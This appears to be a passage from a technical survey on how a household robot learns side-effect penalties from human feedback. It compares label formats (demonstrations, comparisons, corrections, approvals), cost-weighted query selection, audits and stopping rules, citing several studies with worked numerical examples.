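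Random checks also give a fairer estimate of how often the robot does harm. The other rules deliberately pick unusual cases, so the share of rejections among their queries is a poor guide to ordinary behaviour. But when harm is rare, many rejections may be mistakes, so the owner should recheck the rejected steps before trusting the estimate.

The robot's own runs are useful for finding missed harms, because the harms it causes most often are also the most likely to appear there. Unnecessary penalties are harder to find this way, since the robot avoids the places it wrongly treats as harmful. To find such penalties, the owner has to ask about states the robot no longer visits, for example with pictures or a simulator. Replanning also changes where the robot goes, so an audit that found no problems last month may not apply to the current policy.

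The *TraCeS* experiment suggests that some labels can be set aside for audits with little loss, since even choosing all 1,000 runs at random kept the average cost within the limit on ten of twelve tasks. None of the studies in this section measured how many unrecognised harms an audit would find.

Audits still depend on what the person can see. Rahtz and colleagues assume that people can recognise unsafe states or the situations leading up to them, and they warn that future AI systems may cause harm that people can't detect. Even a scratch on an oak floor may be invisible in video from the robot's camera, so the owner may do better to check the floor in person.

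## Mixing label formats and deciding when to stop

Once the robot has chosen a state to ask about, it still has to choose how to ask. At the edge of the delicate rug, it could request approval for one push, have the owner push the box the right way, or show two routes and ask which is better. After each answer, it has to decide whether another question is worth the owner's time.

### Demonstrations before comparisons

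A learner usually gets more information from a demonstration than from a comparison. An owner who steers the box from the door to the table chooses among all the possible routes, while an owner making a comparison chooses between only two. But a demonstration shows only what the owner likes best. If the owner goes around both rugs, the robot doesn't learn which rug to cross when it can't avoid both. It would learn that from a comparison between two routes that each cross a different rug.

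*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves a general version of this point. A comparison can rank any two trajectories, while a demonstration shows only that one trajectory beats the others from the same starting point, so a full set of comparisons leaves less uncertainty about the reward than demonstrations do. The proof doesn't cover how many labels each format needs, and no owner can compare every pair of trajectories.

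When the number of queries is limited, the best label format changes as the robot learns. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, tested this on simulated grids of coloured squares, where the robot had to learn how much red, green and blue each contribute to the reward. Demonstrations ruled out many possible rewards at first but soon stopped helping. Comparisons were slower but ruled out more in the end. An algorithm that could choose either format at each step did best by starting with demonstrations and switching to comparisons. Every simulated answer was perfect, and each query counted equally regardless of format. Jeon and colleagues mention that some formats may take people longer than others, but they didn't test this.

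*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) measured how many comparisons a demonstration can replace. After one demonstration and ten comparisons, a simulated learner was as accurate as with 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft landing task and 20 in a robot arm task, so the demonstration replaced 10 to 25 comparisons. If a comparison takes 12 seconds, as in the study of robot videos described earlier, those comparisons would take two to five minutes, and a demonstration saves time only if it takes less than that to set up and perform.

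They also proved that if the robot is going to receive a demonstration anyway, it should get it before asking questions. The total information from a demonstration $D$ and an answer $q$ is

$$I(\theta; D, q) = I(\theta; D) + I(\theta; q \mid D)$$

where $\theta$ is what the robot wants to learn. The robot can't influence the first term, because the owner decides what to demonstrate. It can influence the second by choosing its question, and it chooses better if it has already seen the demonstration. This reasoning is airtight for one question. For a series, the robot picks each question without planning the later ones, which may not produce the best series.

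Whether to ask for a demonstration at all matters more than when to ask for it. In four simulated tasks, the learner was consistently more accurate when the demonstration came first, but only slightly.

### When demonstrations mislead

With the simulated arm, three demonstrations led to slower learning than one. Bıyık and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are hard to give on this task, and that several poor ones make the learner confident in the wrong reward.

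They also had 15 people teach a real robot arm in two ways. In one, people gave five demonstrations with a keyboard. In the other, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 comparisons. People significantly preferred the second method and the robot it produced, but they didn't find it significantly easier, and several disliked waiting about 45 seconds while the system generated each comparison. Fifteen such waits add up to about 11 minutes, probably several times as long as people spent answering. An owner with two hours should count this time too, unless the robot can prepare questions in advance.

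Poor demonstrations can also waste the questions that follow. Suppose the owner concentrates on the rug while steering the box and happens to pass close to the baby's cot each time. The robot may conclude that the owner prefers paths near the cot, and its first few questions will go towards correcting that mistake.

*Asking Smarter Questions* describes a correction in which the robot looks for relevant features that the demonstrations handled inconsistently, discards what it inferred about them and keeps the rest. The robot also assumes that features a language model classifies as irrelevant have almost no weight. In simulation, this improved on the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. The correction wouldn't help with the cot if the owner passed equally close every time, because the robot would mistake the consistency for a preference.

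The robot can also tell the person which features it is unsure about and ask them to focus on those. In a user study, both the correction and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. But when the robot gives an explanation, it assumes the person ignores all other features. If it asks about the cot and the owner picks a route to avoid the rug, the robot will draw the wrong conclusion about the cot.

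For side-effect penalties, starting with demonstrations isn't always best. Anand and Saisubramanian simulated pairs of formats in both orders. When the robot had to push a box past hazard zones, demonstrations followed by corrections led to less damage with a small budget. When it had to get past vases and some damage was unavoidable, corrections followed by demonstrations worked better. These results are consistent with the proof, which assumes that the learner interprets demonstrations correctly. The learner in these simulations can raise the false alarms described earlier, so a demonstration may add wrong labels as well as information.

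Approvals alone needed many labels but did considerably better when combined with corrections. The best combination depends on the task, so an owner can't look up the right order, and it would be useful if the robot could work it out during training.

### Dividing information by cost

*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) lets a robot choose among demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and yes/no judgments of a trajectory. For each format, the robot finds the question with the highest information gain. When all formats were assumed to take equal effort, it asked for one demonstration and then mostly comparisons in three of the four simulated tasks. In the fourth, where demonstrations weren't available, it started with 14 to 18 corrections and then switched to comparisons.

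Fitzgerald and colleagues then assigned effort scores of 20 to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a comparison and 5 to a yes/no judgment. The robot now asked more yes/no questions, sometimes at the start and sometimes later. On average across the tasks, it learned more for the same total effort than methods restricted to one format. The effort scores were assumptions, and a simulated teacher gave ideal answers.

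The method also divides the information gain by the logarithm of the effort instead of the effort itself, which understates how much more work some formats take than others. A demonstration takes four times as much effort as a yes/no judgment, but it needs only 1.86 times the information gain to be chosen, because $\ln 20 / \ln 5 = 1.86$.

The result depends on the unit of cost. If the costs were in minutes, converting them to seconds would lower the required ratio to 1.24, even though the task would be the same. A cost of exactly 1 would make the formula divide by zero. The information rate that Martín-Urcelay and colleagues use has neither problem, since changing the unit multiplies every format's rate by the same number.

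### Format selection for side effects

The adaptive method by Anand and Saisubramanian first picks a batch of critical states and then asks about all of them in one format. It chooses the format $f$ with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(f) = \frac{\psi(f)}{V_f\, C(f)} + \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f + \epsilon}}$$

Here $\psi(f)$ is the chance that the person answers a request in format $f$, and $C(f)$ is the effort that format requires. The second term is a bonus for little-used formats. In it, $t$ is the current round number, $n_f$ is how many times the person has answered in that format, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero.

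$V_f$ is the average divergence between the person's labels and the model's predictions after training on them. The journal version calls this the information gain, which is confusing because a higher $V_f$ lowers the score. An earlier version, *Adaptive Feedback Selection for Learning to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), defines the gain as the inverse of the divergence. With that definition, the first term is the gain times the chance of an answer, divided by the cost.

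Suppose a request for approval has a gain of 0.2, a 90% chance of an answer and an annotator effort of 1. Without the bonus, its score is 0.2 × 0.9 / 1 = 0.18. A request for a demonstration has a gain of 0.9, a 60% chance of an answer and an effort of 4, so its score is 0.9 × 0.6 / 4 = 0.135. The robot therefore asks for approval, even though a demonstration would teach it more.

Under this definition, a high gain means that the model can reproduce the labels it has just received. This makes some sense, because contradictory labels are hard to learn from. But if the owner approves twenty pushes across plain floor that the model already considered harmless, the divergence is close to zero and the gain is very large, even though the robot has learned nothing. The rule for choosing critical states avoids this problem by using the predictions from before the answers arrived.

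The bonus can outweigh the rest of the score. Suppose that in the tenth round, the owner has given eight sets of approvals and one set of demonstrations. With natural logarithms, the bonuses are 0.54 for approvals and 1.52 for demonstrations, which bring the total scores to 0.72 and 1.65. If the gains stayed the same and the owner answered every request, the robot would have collected about 57 sets of approvals and 42 of demonstrations after 99 rounds. With gains this small, it would divide its requests fairly evenly, regardless of how much effort each format takes.

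A format in which the owner never answers is a bigger problem. The count $n_f$ stays at zero, so the bonus stays huge. The published algorithm also subtracts the cost from the budget even when no answer arrives, so a robot following it could spend its whole budget asking for demonstrations from someone who refuses to give any. A limit on unanswered requests would prevent this.

### The robot-arm study

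In Anand and Saisubramanian's robot-arm study, each of the 30 participants tried four methods, in an order that varied between people. They gave approvals and comparisons after watching simulated actions on a screen. They moved the real arm to give demonstrations, and also to give corrections, but only if the robot's simulated action looked unsafe.

Before the main test, people practised each format on four queries, then rated how much effort it took and how likely they would be to answer. The robot used these ratings as its values for effort and the probability of an answer. The table shows the average penalty the robot incurred afterwards with each method and the workload people reported, with standard errors in brackets.

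| Method | Penalty | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, choosing both states and formats | 3.83 (1.21) | 2.34 (0.12) |
| Choosing formats by how reliably the person seems to answer | 5.00 (0.00) | 2.64 (0.19) |
| Choosing states but always asking for demonstrations | 10.50 (0.37) | 2.56 (0.19) |
| Choosing formats but picking states at random | 11.55 (1.57) | 2.26 (0.15) |

The full method clearly did less damage than the two lowest-ranked methods. Its 1.17-point lead over the reliability-based method is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance. The article reports no significance test for the penalties. Since the reliability-based method also mixes formats, the study supports mixing formats and choosing states carefully, but it doesn't show that this scoring formula is better than the alternative.

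Judging by the standard errors, the methods also seem to differ in consistency. An error of 0.00 means that the reliability-based robot got a penalty of 5 every time, equivalent to one mild collision. For the full method, if the errors describe variation among the 30 people, at least one person's robot must have had a penalty of about 15 or more, given the reported average and error. Someone who can't risk serious damage might therefore prefer the reliability-based robot.

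The evidence on workload is weaker. The full method's workload rating wasn't significantly lower than any other method's. Only random states and the reliability-based method differed significantly. Among the individual formats, the only significant difference was that people rated approval as less work than demonstration (2.11 compared with 2.62).

These ratings are hard to use to compare how much effort labels take. The scale starts at 1, so a rating of 2 doesn't mean twice as much effort as a rating of 1, and dividing 2.62 by 2.11 doesn't show that a demonstration takes 24% more effort than an approval. If an approval takes 2 seconds and moving the arm takes 30, the demonstration takes 15 times as long. The article's main text doesn't report seconds per label. Sessions lasted about an hour, including the practice and questionnaires, so people spent less than 15 minutes on each method on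 average.

In the simulated driving task, the learned penalties made the car too cautious. The journal version reports an average task cost of 64.8 for the full method, about a quarter more than the 51.4 for an agent that knew the true penalties. An agent that ignored damage averaged 36.1. In the other two tasks, the full method's task cost was close to that of the agent with the true penalties.

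### Wrong answers and changing costs

Anand and Saisubramanian assume that answers are accurate and immediate, and that each format has a fixed cost and a fixed chance of an answer. Small departures from these assumptions can change which format is best. The table repeats the earlier example, again without the bonus.

| Situation | Score for approval | Score for demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.180 | 0.135 |
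| 5% of approval answers are wrong | 0.128 | 0.135 |
| The owner is already holding the arm, so a demonstration costs 2.5 | 0.180 | 0.216 |
| Ignoring a request costs nothing | 0.200 | 0.225 |

The second row applies a 5% error rate, which removes 29% of the information in an evenly split yes/no answer, and assumes that demonstrations are unaffected. Fitzgerald and colleagues note that mistakes differ between formats. A wrong yes/no answer gives the robot the opposite of what the person meant, while an imperfect demonstration may still show an acceptable way to do the task. They suggest estimating reliability separately for each format.

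The effort a label takes also changes during a session. The owner has to walk over to the robot only once to give several demonstrations in a row. Asking about a whole batch of states in one format therefore saves the owner from moving back and forth between the screen and the arm. But the robot then can't ask for a correction beside the vase and an approval in the hallway within the same batch, even though using different formats in different places was part of the original motivation.

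The last row depends on whether the budget limits the number of requests or the owner's time. If it limits requests, an ignored request uses up part of the budget, so the robot should prefer formats that people usually answer. If it limits time, an ignored request uses almost none of the budget, so the robot should divide the gain from an answer by the time the answer takes, and by that measure the demonstration is the best choice.

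Delays can create errors too. If the robot moves one square per second and the owner takes a second to react, a complaint about the rug's edge may be attached to the next square. Pausing the robot at each question avoids this but makes the session longer.

### When to stop asking

The simplest rule is to stop when the budget runs out. Bıyık and colleagues propose stopping earlier if no remaining question is worth its cost:

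$$\max_Q \left[ I(\theta; q \mid Q) - c(Q) \right] < 0$$

Here $Q$ is a possible question, $q$ is the answer and $c(Q)$ is the cost. They prove that this is the best time to stop, because answers overlap and so asking a question later doesn't make it more valuable on average. The rule worked well in simulations, though the main tests used a cost that favoured easily interpreted questions and didn't measure anyone's time.

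To use the rule, the owner has to express time in bits. If the owner considers one bit worth 100 seconds, a 25-second question takes time worth 0.25 bits, and the robot stops once its best question would provide less than that.

Bits don't measure how much damage an answer could prevent. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 2% chance that a vase is an heirloom with a penalty of 1,000, and that otherwise it is worthless. Asking provides only 0.14 bits, so under the rule the robot wouldn't ask. The expected penalty for breaking the vase is 20, so if going around it takes 25 extra steps, a robot that minimizes the expected sum of penalties and extra steps will knock it over. If it asked first, it would take the detour only in the 2% of cases where the vase is an heirloom, and the expected sum would fall from 20 to 0.5. By contrast, a question about whether the penalty for dirtying a rug is 5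 or 6 could provide a full bit without changing the robot's route. For side effects, it makes more sense to compare the effort of answering a question with the damage and delay that the answer is likely to save.

Anand and Saisubramanian use a threshold instead. The robot stops when the divergence between the collected labels and the model's predictions falls to a chosen value, $\delta$. A smaller $\delta$ means more questions and a closer fit. In the simulations, stopping this way led to about as little damage as using the full budget of 400, with fewer queries. (The loop in the published pseudocode has the condition the wrong way round and would keep going when the divergence is small.)

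A small divergence shows only that the model fits the answers it has received. It could still be wrong about a kind of rug that nobody has judged, and, as noted earlier, it can mix up which action is harmful even when the divergence is zero.

The method is supposed to check the threshold over all states, which doesn't solve the problem because states without an answer have only placeholder labels. In the 2024 preprint, these placeholders all start as "safe", so agreement on them only means that the model predicts those states are safe. In the journal version, they start as random categories, which a good model shouldn't match. That version also updates the predictions only for the states just queried.

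A fairer test is a random audit like the one described earlier, with the model's predictions recorded before the owner answers. A short audit proves little, since a model that predicts all 20 answers correctly could still have an error rate as high as 14%.

Repeating a short test until the model passes is risky. A model that is wrong 10% of the time has a 35% chance of getting all ten answers right on a ten-question test. If the owner runs a new ten-question test after each of three rounds, the model has a 72% chance of passing at least once, even if it hasn't improved. It would be safer to decide on the size of the final test in advance and set aside time for it. If the model fails, the owner can add the test answers to the training data, but the next test will need new questions.
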